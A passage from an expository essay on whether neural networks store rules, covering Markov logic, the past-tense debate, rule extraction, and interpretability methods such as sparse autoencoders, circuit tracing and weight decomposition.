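If this is the only rule and it has weight $w$, a bird flies with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. A weight of 2 gives 0.88, as for the implication in the Boltzmann machine. As the weight grows, the probability approaches 1, and in the limit the rule is hard, meaning it has no exceptions. Richardson and Domingos proved that ordinary logic is the special case in which all weights are equal and tend to infinity.

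Finite weights let a program use rules that conflict. If the rules "all birds fly", "no penguin flies" and "all penguins are birds" are all hard, the program reaches a contradiction as soon as it learns of a penguin, and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose instead that "birds fly" has a weight of 3 and "penguins don't fly" has a weight of 6, while "penguins are birds" stays hard. A penguin breaks the first rule if it doesn't fly and the second if it does, so the odds against its flying are $e^{6-3}$, or about 20 to 1. Any other bird flies with a probability of 0.95.

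If the program knows only that something is a bird, the probability that it flies is 0.91, because the bird might be a penguin. The weight of "birds fly" is still 3, which would give a probability of 0.95 if it were the only rule. Richardson and Domingos note that, in general, when rules share terms, their weights no longer correspond one to one with their probabilities. The difficulty that the duplicate alerts caused can therefore arise even when the rules are written out explicitly.

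Richardson and Domingos tested the method on a university computer science department, using it to predict who advised which student. Four volunteers from the department supplied 96 rules, such as that a student has at most one advisor, and that the advisor is an author of any paper the student writes. Most of the rules were usually true, but they contradicted one another when treated as hard rules. So for a purely logical comparison, Richardson and Domingos had to look for worlds that satisfied as many of the rules as possible.

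A learner's behaviour can be graded even when every rule it uses is strict. In *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) modelled how people learn a category from a few examples. Their ideal learner considers strict definitions such as "large and red", initially favours short ones, and allows for a small chance that any example is misleading. Because a few examples rarely settle which definition is right, the learner assigns a probability to each and averages over them. If it gives 0.6 to "large", 0.3 to "large and red" and 0.1 to "red", it will put a large blue object in the category with probability 0.6 and a small red one with probability 0.1, although each definition is all-or-nothing. The model agreed well with people's judgements in several well-known experiments, and Goodman and colleagues concluded that we don't have to choose between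 rules and statistics.

Softness alone therefore does not distinguish neural networks from other systems. This weakens the behavioural evidence in particular for Hinton's claim, because we would also expect graded answers from a set of weighted sentences, or from uncertainty about which strict rule is correct.

A smaller difference is which parts of a rule can be soft. *Recursive Random Fields* (2007) points out that Markov logic softens a rule as a whole but leaves an "or" inside it strict. If a rule covers birds that are "injured or very young", a given bird either meets that condition or doesn't. In a network with hidden layers, a bird can meet the condition to a degree, and nobody has to write the condition.

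### What hidden layers add

Hinton (1989) gave a reason why a network needs conditions of its own. If a type of object can be either black or white, the brightness of a single pixel is no evidence that such an object is present. The evidence is in relations between pixels, such as edges.

The fraud detector has the same need when the meaning of one clue depends on another. Thieves often buy plane tickets with stolen cards, so a ticket might be slightly suspicious on its own, as might a payment in a new country. Together they should be reassuring, since the customer has probably gone on holiday. A single unit can't give all these answers, because each clue needs a positive weight to raise suspicion on its own, and two positive weights together raise the total more than either does alone.

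One hidden unit is enough to solve the problem. It can be a rectified linear unit, which passes on its total if this is positive and otherwise puts out zero. Let $f$ be 1 for a foreign payment, let $t$ be 1 for a ticket, and let both be 0 otherwise. The hidden unit computes $\max(0, f+t-1)$, so it comes on only when both clues are present. The log-odds of fraud are then

$$z = -4.6 + 1.6f + 1.1t - 3.4\max(0,\,f+t-1)$$

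With neither clue, the probability of fraud is 1 per cent. A foreign payment alone raises it to 4.7 per cent and a ticket alone to 2.9, but both together lower it to 0.5. The hidden unit detects travellers, and its negative weight overrides the two simpler rules.

The hidden unit can also be seen as a switch. When it is off, the last term vanishes and the formula is $-4.6 + 1.6f + 1.1t$; when it is on, the formula becomes $-1.2 - 1.8f - 2.3t$, in which both clues count in the customer's favour. In a network with many rectified linear units, each pattern of active and inactive units likewise selects its own linear formula. Units in later layers take sums of earlier units' outputs as input, so the rules that apply in one layer help determine which rules apply in the next.

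This scheme is much richer than a list of weighted clues, and it fits Hinton's micro-inferences, whose conditions are features the network has learned. But "rule" is a looser description of it, because a clue that counts for guilt under one pattern of activity and for innocence under another has no single strength.

### Exact translations

Since the pattern of active units selects a formula, the whole network can be written as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests leading to an answer. Aytekin (2022) showed how to do this without approximation in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*. Each test checks whether a unit's total is positive, and each path ends at the linear formula for the path's pattern of active units.

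One of his examples is a network with four hidden units, trained to square numbers using 5,000 points between −2.5 and 2.5. The units pass on 30 per cent of a negative total instead of nothing, which does not affect the argument. Four units have 16 possible patterns, but only five can occur, because a number below −1.16, for example, cannot also be above 0.32.

| If $x$ is | the network computes |
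|---|---|
| below −1.16 | $-3.67x - 3.22$ |
| between −1.16 and 0.11 | $-1.00x - 0.12$ |
| between 0.11 and 0.32 | $2.37x - 0.50$ |
| between 0.32 and 1 | $0.55x + 0.09$ |
| above 1 | $3.47x - 2.83$ |

The translation reveals two flaws in the network. Aytekin points out that the boundaries are lopsided, so the network has not learned the symmetry between positive and negative numbers. It will also fail outside the range it was trained on. For $x = 10$, the last formula gives about 32, but the right answer is 100.

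The problem is that the tree can become very large. Aytekin calculates that a first layer of 64 units would give it at least $2^{64}$ branches, or about 18 billion billion, before any pruning. For units with a smooth response, such as the logistic function, the tree becomes infinitely wide, and he concedes that this result may not be useful. His proof does not cover attention heads, which multiply parts of the input by one another, so knowing which units are active no longer reduces the network to a linear formula.

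An older translation suits smooth units better. Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, proved that a certain class of networks is equivalent to systems of fuzzy rules, whose conditions can hold to any degree between 0 and 1. With one hidden layer of logistic units, each hidden unit becomes a rule of the form "if this weighted sum is large, add so much to the output", and the logistic function gives the degree to which the sum counts as large. To break the condition into separate conditions on each input, they introduced a new logical operation. It combines degrees $a$ and $b$ into

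$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

which is what one gets by adding the log-odds of $a$ and $b$. Two conditions that each hold to degree 0.8 together give 0.94.

Researchers can also translate in the other direction. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) proves that any decision tree can be written as a three-layer network, with one first-layer unit for each test in the tree. More recent work on the subject includes *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025).

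### Why translation proves little

These theorems give little support to Hinton's view that networks are collections of rules, because almost any other kind of system could be translated into rules too. Richardson and Domingos prove that Markov logic can represent every probability distribution over a finite set of discrete variables. In their proof, they write one rule for each possible state of the world and use the logarithm of the state's probability as the rule's weight. With 30 yes-or-no variables, this takes more than a billion rules, each of which applies to only one state. The same method would work for a distribution chosen at random.

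This is the huge table of probabilities discussed under the behavioural reading, with each entry renamed a rule. The fuzzy translation has a similar weakness. It turns each hidden unit into a rule whose condition is the unit's weighted sum, so the rule is no easier to understand than the unit. Hinton made a related point about representations in 1989. Whether a concept is spread over many units or confined to one depends on the language used to describe it, and one can always invent a language in which the same network has one unit per concept.

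The theorems also don't establish how many rules a network contains. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee show that $M$ neurons can represent a decision tree with $2^M$ leaves. A network of 30 neurons may therefore contain 30 rules or about a billion, depending on whether we count neurons or paths through the tree. The paths are not separate pieces of knowledge, because they share the same few parameters. Hinton's claim about a vast number of regularities needs a way of counting them that doesn't make every small network a vast collection.

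The claim that weights act as rules is meaningful only if the rules are few compared with the cases they cover, as Ackley and colleagues explain. A Boltzmann machine with 30 visible units and 10 hidden ones has 820 adjustable numbers, but its visible units have over a billion possible states. Those 820 numbers could not closely approximate most probability distributions over the states. If the machine still predicts well, its environment must have regularities, and the weights must have captured some of them. The success of a table with a billion entries would not support that conclusion. A large model can have millions of rules, as long as the cases are far more numerous.

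A rule must also apply to many cases, because one that covers only a single remembered example is just an entry in a table, even if its weight is soft. In a Markov logic program, for example, one weight on "birds fly" covers every bird, including birds that somebody adds later.

The mechanistic reading requires a network's parts to have separable effects, as well as being few and reusable. The traveller unit in the fraud example meets this condition, because removing it would raise the probability of fraud from 0.5 per cent to 13 per cent for payments with both clues and leave the answers for all other payments unchanged. The duplicate alerts don't meet it. The two sets of weights gave identical answers, but removing one of the two weights of 1.15 takes away only half the effect of the test payment, while removing the −2.70 from the other set makes the payment look far more suspicious than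 it is. Researchers cannot tell from a network's behaviour which of these cases it resembles, so they need methods for finding its parts and changing them.

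## Does rule-like behaviour need stored rules?

The family trees in Hinton's experiment had no exceptions, so the experiment could not show whether soft rules have any advantage over hard ones. English verbs are a better test. Thousands of them form the past tense with "-ed", and even preschool children extend the ending to verbs they have never heard. About 180 others, such as "come" and "feel", form it differently. Since 1986, researchers have argued about whether people who use "-ed" correctly must have a rule for it stored in their minds.

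### The 1986 model

Children seem to learn the past tense in three stages. At first they know only a few past forms, mostly common irregular ones such as "came" and "went", and usually use them correctly. Later they learn many regular verbs and begin to say "comed", "goed" or even "camed". If an experimenter persuades them to call some action "ricking", they will say that somebody "ricked". Finally the irregular forms return, but children still add "-ed" to new verbs. The middle stage is the classic evidence for a stored rule, because children are unlikely to have copied "comed" from adults.

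In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland tried to reproduce these stages in a network that contained no such rule. They agreed that speakers know the rule implicitly, but denied that the mind must therefore hold a statement of it in some inaccessible code. They compared the case to a honeycomb. The hive contains no statement of the honeycomb's regular pattern, which forms because compressed balls of wax push against one another.

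The network's input was a set of units that were either on or off, which could not by itself represent the order of sounds in a word. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore divided each verb into overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" has three: start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. With 35 sounds there are 42,875 possible triples, and a unit for each would have required about two billion connections, so they made each unit stand for a triple of phonetic properties, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth. They used 460 of these units for the verb and 460 for its past tense, with a connection from every input unit to every output unit and no hidden layer. They also turned on most of the units for similar triples so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over to similar verbs.

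A miniature version with eight input and eight output units shows why such a network goes through stages. Each input pattern turns on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The correct output keeps the first two and swaps 7 with 8, so that 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The only exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each, and it then got each output unit right about 90 per cent of the time. Next they trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds it was wrongly swapping 7 and 8 in the exception too, because 17 of every 18 examples pushed the weights in that direction. After 40 rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, and after 500 it got nearly everything right. By then, no single weight held either the rule or the exception. Strong weights from units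 1 and 4 together overrode the swap, and other weights had shifted to keep the output correct for similar regular patterns such as 1-5-7.

Rumelhart and McClelland trained the full model in the same way. They began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and went through them ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. Performance on the common irregular verbs fell as soon as the new verbs were added. For about 20 rounds, forms like "comed" and "camed" were together stronger than the correct forms. By the end, the model made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Like children, it also tended to leave verbs unchanged if they already ended in "t" or "d".

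The main test used 86 verbs that the model had never trained on. The model got over 90 per cent of the output units right, where chance would give 50 per cent. To turn the active units into words, a second program searched for strings of sounds that would account for them. Rumelhart and McClelland counted every string above a certain strength as a response.

| Responses to the 72 new regular verbs | Number of verbs |
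|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and a wrong one | 12 |
| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| No response | 6 |

The model's responses thus included the correct form for 60 of the 66 verbs it responded to. It also never chose the wrong pronunciation of "-ed", which sounds different in "walked", "jogged" and "sweated". It mostly regularized the 14 new irregular verbs, giving "catched" and "digged", but its responses for "weep" and "cling" included "wept" and "clung". Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that young schoolchildren gave regular forms for only 51 per cent of the made-up verbs in a well-known experiment.

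Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a rule need only be a description of the language. In their model, one procedure produces every past tense, whether the verb is regular or irregular, familiar or new. So a child does not have to work out what the rules are, "nor even that there are rules".

### Pinker and Prince's objections

In a long 1988 critique, *On Language and Connectionism*, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince counted 24 failures among the 72 regular verbs in the same test, because they included every verb for which the correct form was not the only response. They also pointed out bizarre answers such as "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured". The model also produced "mailed" and "toured", so these two errors are less serious than the six verbs for which it gave no response, which included "jump" and "pump". Any adult can give the past tense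 of "jump", and a rule that adds an ending to any stem would work whatever the stem sounded like.

Pinker and Prince traced this failure to the model's lack of anything that stands for a verb stem as such. Everything it learns is attached to particular sounds, so a verb with an unfamiliar combination of sounds may get no ending at all. Many languages form words by copying the whole stem, roughly as in "boom-boom", and the model could learn to do this only for stems that resembled its training examples. (Whether other networks can learn operations on variables is a separate question.)

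The model also has to give verbs that sound the same the same past tense, although the past tense of "ring" is "rang" and that of "wring" is "wrung". Extra input units for meaning could separate these two. They would help less with "ringed", as in "the general ringed the city with artillery", or with "flied out" in baseball. Pinker and Prince argued that these verbs are regular because speakers derive them from nouns, regardless of what the verbs mean.

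Other objections concerned the coding of sounds. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, yet sounds often change places in this way as languages develop, as when "brid" became "bird". The Australian language Oykangand distinguishes "albal" (straight) from "albalbal" (ramrod straight), but the two words contain exactly the same triples. With this coding, the network could also learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to leave every word alone, although no human language forms words by reversing them.

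Pinker and Prince's most effective objection was to the order of training. The model began to make errors like "comed" exactly when Rumelhart and McClelland raised the share of regular verbs from 20 to 80 per cent. Pinker and Prince examined records of children's speech and found that about half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, before and after such errors began. Plurals are further evidence that children don't need such a shift to start making these errors. Irregular plurals are rare even among common nouns, but a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times before he first said "foots". The model therefore matched the type and timing of children's errors for a reason that does not apply to children. This undermines it as a theory of how children learn, but a single set of weights can still hold both a general pattern and its exceptions.

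### One rule plus memory

Pinker and Prince proposed two mechanisms instead. Speakers memorize irregular forms one by one, which would explain why the surviving irregular verbs are either very common or members of families such as "blow", "grow" and "throw". These families have no strict boundaries, since "flow" and "glow" are regular. The second mechanism is a rule that adds "-ed" to any stem unless a memorized form blocks it. On this theory, degrees of resemblance between verbs matter only in memory, and the rule itself is all-or-nothing.

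They did not claim that children learn the rule all at once. To show how much of the model's success did not depend on using a network, they sketched a symbolic program that makes the same kinds of error. It forms a narrow rule for each verb, merges rules that make the same change, and adds 1 to a rule's strength for every example. When several rules apply to a verb, the program scores each one by multiplying the share of the verb's features that the rule's condition covers by the rule's strength. "Spoke" might at first score 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, against 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for "speaked". Once the "-ed" rule reaches a strength of 4, "speaked" scores 0.8 and overtakes "spoke". Explicit rules can therefore produce competition between graded regularities and the childlike errors that result.

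The two sides restated the dispute in a pair of articles in 2002. According to McClelland and Patterson, if children learn a rule that applies to anything marked as a verb stem, they should acquire it suddenly, and it should work equally well whatever the verb sounds like or means. A network should learn the pattern gradually and be sensitive to both sound and meaning. They argued that the evidence favoured the network on all three points. However, gradual learning is weak evidence for the network, because the rules in Pinker and Prince's sketch also gain strength gradually. Sensitivity to sound and meaning is harder to reconcile with a rule that ignores both, though it could arise if speakers also memorize some regular forms.

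Defenders of the two mechanisms emphasized how different the two kinds of verb are, and cited patients whose brain damage had impaired one kind more than the other. Similarly, in reading, some patients lose the ability to read words with exceptional spellings and others lose the general spelling patterns. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, cautioned that such cases may show that there are two routes without showing that either contains rules. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won, but thought the 1986 model had helped turn the study of language towards its statistical structure.

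### Modern networks and new words

Many of the 1988 objections were to a network that was soon out of date. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) returned to the problem with an encoder-decoder network, a type then common in language technology. The encoder takes in the verb one sound at a time and the decoder produces the past tense in the same way, so the order of the sounds no longer has to be coded in triples. They found that this design answers most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms without simplifying the task. The old model's failures were therefore largely due to its coding and its simple structure, and they give little reason to think that networks in general need a stored rule.

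It is less clear that the newer network resembles people. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are We There Yet?*, compared its inflections of invented verbs with human judgements. They trained it repeatedly from different random weights and found that its agreement with people varied from run to run. They then treated each run as one participant and combined the results. The combined results still matched the human judgements less well than an older program by the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes, which learns explicit but soft rules. As in Pinker and Prince's sketch, the program generalizes from pairs of verbs and scores each rule for reliability.

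Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, asked a similar question about a language model. English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity", and those in "-ish" take "-ness", so a rule and an analogy with known words predict the same result. Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary, as in "sensitivity" but "effectiveness", and "curiosity" but "seriousness". For a new adjective with one of these endings, a rule and an analogy can predict different nouns.

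Hofmann and colleagues studied GPT-J, a model from 2021 with six billion weights, because its training text is public. They fitted two much simpler programs to the adjectives in that text. One was Albright and Hayes's rule learner. The other was an analogical program, which stores known adjectives and chooses an ending for a new one by giving the most weight to the most similar adjectives. They compared both programs' predictions with GPT-J's choices for 200 invented adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive". The two programs matched GPT-J equally well on the regular types, but the analogical program matched it much better on the variable ones. GPT-J was also sensitive to how often individual words occurred in its training text, even for regular types, which a uniform rule would not predict.

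These results count against the idea that GPT-J forms such nouns with a modest number of general rules, even if each rule has a strength. They fit better with a very large number of narrow regularities. But the narrower these regularities are, the more they resemble entries in a table. The study also covers only one small part of English and one fairly old model.

### Where do soft rules belong?

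Hofmann and colleagues took their results to suggest that GPT-J compares new words with stored examples. To decide whether good predictions of its choices can support that conclusion, we need to know how applying a rule differs from judging similarity. Hahn and Chater argued that they differ in how a new case is matched to what is stored.

Suppose the new case is a large, brown, furry animal that barks. A system with the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" checks whether the animal meets both conditions. A system that relies on similarity compares the animal with stored examples and gives it the label of the most similar one. Similarity is a matter of degree, whereas the rule's condition is either met or not. The condition also leaves out most of the animal's features, while a stored example is described as fully as the new animal. The same stored information can be used in both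 ways. "Monkeys like bananas" works as a rule when the new animal is a monkey, and as the basis for an analogy when it is a gorilla.

| | Stored item is more abstract than the new case | Stored item is equally specific |
|---|---|---|
| Match must be complete | Rule | List of remembered cases |
| Match can be partial | Prototype, such as a list of typical features | Similarity to remembered cases |

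On this scheme, a soft rule still counts as a rule. Hahn and Chater include probabilistic rules and rules with exceptions among the rules that need a complete match. The weighted rule "birds fly" applies as fully to a penguin as to a sparrow, and does not apply to a bat at all. Only its conclusion is uncertain. The competing rules in Pinker and Prince's sketch are soft in the same way.

Networks with hidden layers can also allow a condition to be partially met. If a unit becomes more active the more a shape looks like a beak, the match is partial and the stored description is abstract, as with prototypes. Hahn and Chater leave open whether to call this similarity, but they do not count it as applying a rule. Much of what Hinton calls a rule would therefore fall outside their definition, even if researchers found a separate unit for each one.

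They go further and place networks trained by backpropagation outside the table. Such a network keeps no list of past cases, and in their view it does not match the input to its weights; activity just flows through them. Similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs without any comparison, just as similar rocks make similar splashes. Nor can behaviour alone show whether a system stores a rule. For example, an animal might belong to a category if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. A written rule, a comparison with a prototype and a single unit with a threshold can all give the same answers.

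By this standard, the analogical program's success does not show that GPT-J looks up stored adjectives, just as "goed" does not show that a child has a stored rule. GPT-J's attention heads do make graded comparisons between vectors, but these vectors represent tokens in the text the model is processing, not remembered training examples.

Hahn and Chater's exclusion of networks is convincing for the 1986 model, which uses the same weights for hundreds of verbs. It is less convincing for the traveller unit in the fraud example, which activates only when a payment is foreign and the customer has bought a ticket. The unit requires a complete match to an abstract condition, even though that condition exists only as weights. Hahn and Chater would reply that the unit carries out a procedure without representing a rule. The mechanistic reading depends on such units whichever description is right.

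## Can the rules be read out of a trained network?

The traveller unit is easy to interpret because somebody designed it, but the mechanistic reading depends on finding similar parts that arose through training. Researchers have been trying to extract rules from trained networks since the 1980s.

### Rule extraction in the 1990s

The obvious method is to list, for each unit, every combination of inputs that turns it on. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, found that such lists become too long to read. For one network, a version of this method produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. They noticed that many of these rules were variations on a single pattern, "at least M of these N conditions". Writing the pattern as one rule can make the list much shorter. For example, "at least 10 of these 20 conditions" replaces 184,756 ordinary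 rules, one for each possible set of ten.

Their own method sorts a unit's weights into groups of similar size, replaces each weight with its group's average, and drops any group that never makes a difference. Suppose a unit has three weights of 6.1 and four of 1.1, and turns on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than 11. Two strong inputs give 12.2, which is enough, but one strong input and all four weak ones give only 10.5. The weak inputs therefore never matter, and the unit's rule is "at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs".

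If the threshold were 10, one strong input and all four weak ones would also turn the unit on. The exact rule would then be "at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs, or 1 of them and all 4 weak ones". Leaving out the second half makes the rule easier to read, but it then gives the wrong answer for 3 of the 128 possible inputs. This lowers its fidelity, which is the share of cases where the rule gives the same answer as the network. Towell and Shavlik observed that most mismatches come from the combined effect of small weights that the rules leave out. If Hinton is right that a network's knowledge consists largely of weak influences, this kind of extraction loses some of the knowledge it is meant to recover.

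Towell and Shavlik extracted rules from a network trained to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the activity of a gene. They reduced about 3,000 connections to nine rules, one of which requires at least three of five particular DNA letters to be in their places. On average, the rules gave the same answer as the network for 99 per cent of the training examples, and for 93 per cent on a second DNA problem. But they repeated only 10 per cent of the network's mistakes on the first problem and 31 per cent on the second. Any good set of rules for the task would match the network's correct answers, so shared mistakes would have been better evidence that these were the network's own rules.

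Extracting rules was also easier because Towell and Shavlik had built each network from a rough set of rules from biology, so the hidden units had meanings before training began. They assumed that training left those meanings roughly unchanged and that every unit was either fully on or fully off.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided these assumptions by using only the network's inputs and outputs. Their program, TREPAN, fits a decision tree to the network's answers, and each test in the tree is an "at least M of N" condition. It can run the network on invented cases, so it never runs out of examples, and it uses at least 1,000 to choose each test. It extends the tree at the branch where doing so could most improve agreement with the network, and stops at 15 tests.

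| Task | Network's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | Accuracy of a tree learned directly from the data | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The trees had only 9 to 12 tests on average, yet they were more accurate than trees learned without the network's help. This result is useful, but it is evidence only about the network's behaviour, because TREPAN would also produce a tree of rules for a system that contains none. Craven and Shavlik point out that it would work just as well on a program that classifies each new case by finding the most similar stored examples.

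### From units to sparse features

Reading a large language model one unit at a time fails for a different reason: its representations are distributed, as Hinton expected. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives superposition as a likely cause, meaning that the model has more concepts to represent than it has units, so the concepts have to share units.

A network with two units can represent three concepts. Suppose concept A produces the activity (1, 0), B produces (−0.5, 0.87) and C produces (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows 120 degrees apart. The first unit responds to all three concepts, so no simple label fits it, but each concept is still easy to detect from both units together. A rectified unit can test for A by multiplying the activity by A's arrow, number by number, and adding the products. The sum is 1 if A is present alone and −0.5 if B or C is present alone,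 and the rectified unit turns the negative value into zero. This arrangement depends on the concepts rarely occurring together. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and both units are at zero.

In a real model nobody knows the arrows in advance. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first, can learn them. It describes each vector of activity $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

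$$x \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j, \qquad f_j(x) = \max(0,\; e_j\cdot x)$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction that represents feature $j$, and $f_j(x)$ is how active the feature is, computed with a learned detector $e_j$. Training reduces the difference between the two sides and penalizes feature activity, so that only a few features are active for any one input. Researchers then label each feature by reading the text passages that activate it most.

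Many, but not all, of the resulting features have an obvious theme. Ameisen and colleagues grouped one feature with features for Michael Jordan, although it responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

### Causal intervention

Examples of text in which a feature is active show what the feature correlates with, but not whether it affects the network's output. To test that, researchers intervene on the feature by setting it to zero, strengthening it, reversing it, or replacing its value with one from a different input. They then run the rest of the network and compare the output with the original.

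A single intervention can give a misleading result. If two parts can each do the same job, removing one changes nothing, even when the job is essential. If two parts push the answer in opposite directions by equal amounts, removing both leaves the answer unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it. Researchers therefore need to test parts in combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional part.

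### Tracing a circuit for one prompt

A rule connects a condition to a consequence, so a list of features alone does not provide rules. Circuit tracing adds the connections. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. While an autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a model, a transcoder takes the input to a layer of ordinary hidden units and predicts their output, using features of which only a few are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the predicted outputs of all later layers of this kind.

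The team trained such transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. When they replaced the hidden units of the 18-layer model with up to 10 million features, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50 per cent of the test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure leaves out the easiest predictions.

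To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing remainder back as a fixed correction and hold the attention shares at their original values. The altered model then gives exactly the same output as the original, though only because the correction guarantees it. With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product,

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The total input to a feature is the sum of these influences, as in the fraud detector. Drawn as arrows, they form a graph that can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the features and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

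One prompt gives the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that favour their initials, and these activate features that favour "DAG" as a whole. The researchers tested this by reversing groups of features. Reversing the features for a word weakened those for its initial, and reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened those for "DA".

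These tests support the account, but they could have been stricter. The team also held attention fixed during the interventions, so the tests could not detect effects that work by redirecting attention. For each group, they reported the range of layers where the intervention most reduced the answer's probability. The graph shows what information moves between words, but not why the attention heads move it. In the acronym example, "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and the authors suspect that it mainly contributes to the attention shares.

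### Rules for attention heads

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to explain what circuit tracing leaves out. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They then asked which pairs of words would activate each output feature.

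Two numbers determine the effect of a pair. Let $q$ be a feature of the current word, $k$ a feature of an earlier word and $u$ the output feature. The scores are

$$\text{attention}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k, \qquad \text{value}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u$$

where the three matrices $W$ hold the head's learned weights. The attention score measures how strongly the current word draws attention to the earlier one, and the value score measures how much the earlier word then adds to the output feature.

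If the attention and value scores are both positive, Friedman and colleagues call the result a skip-gram rule. For example, one first-layer feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier. If the attention score is high but the value score is negative, the earlier word draws attention away from the others and suppresses the feature. They call this an absence rule. One feature responds to the end of a web address unless "twitter" has appeared in the text. Examples of text that activate the feature would not reveal this exception, because the feature is inactive when the exception applies. When the researchers inserted one to four copies of such distracting words, the features became less active as the number of copies rose. They also found counting rules, such as a feature that becomes more active the more often "games" appears.

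About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the features well. The fit was worse in later layers, and more than a quarter of the features in the first layer also had an absence rule. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish the 100 passages that activated a feature most from 100 random passages that did not activate it. It also measured whether the rules predicted a feature's activity, not how much of GPT-2's next-word prediction they recovered. The rules leave out the layers of ordinary hidden units, and Friedman and colleagues had no formal description of what the output features mean.

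These are probably the closest thing to Hinton's little rules that anyone has extracted from a language model. Attention makes them compete, and the outcome depends on their strengths. But a full description of the model could contain too many rules for anyone to read. If each of the 144 heads had a thousand such features, with 100 rules per feature, there would be over 14 million rules for a model with about 124 million weights.

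### Splitting the weights themselves

Sparse features describe a network's activity, which changes with every input, but the network's knowledge is in its weights. In 2025, Braun and colleagues, and then Bushnaq and colleagues, introduced methods for splitting the weights directly into parts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that both methods look for parts that add up to the original network, with only a few needed for any one input. Both groups worked mainly with toy networks, and their methods could recover mechanisms the researchers already knew. This left open whether the methods would work on a language model.

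Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model, though a tiny one with four layers and 67 million weights. They write each matrix of weights as a sum of very simple matrices,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each part measures how strongly its input matches one pattern, $v_c$, and adds a proportional amount of another pattern, $u_c$, to the output. This has the form of a soft rule, one whose condition can hold to any degree.

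There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. Bushnaq and colleagues show that a poor criterion could allow a separate part for every text in the training data, which reproduces the network's output on that text while all other parts are declared irrelevant to it. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the parts would amount to a lookup table, with the same defect as the translations that turn every table entry into a rule. To exclude such solutions, the researchers require that the output stay the same when parts marked as unimportant are switched off or turned down in any combination. They can't try every combination, so they test random ones and search for the most damaging ones.

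The method found about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. The researchers measured how much of the model's ability these parts recover by comparing the parts' prediction errors with those of the original model at earlier stages in training.

| What remains in the model | Prediction error | Training needed to reach the same error |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
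| All the parts, without the unexplained remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| All important parts, with the others turned down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the important parts | 2.94 | 12% |

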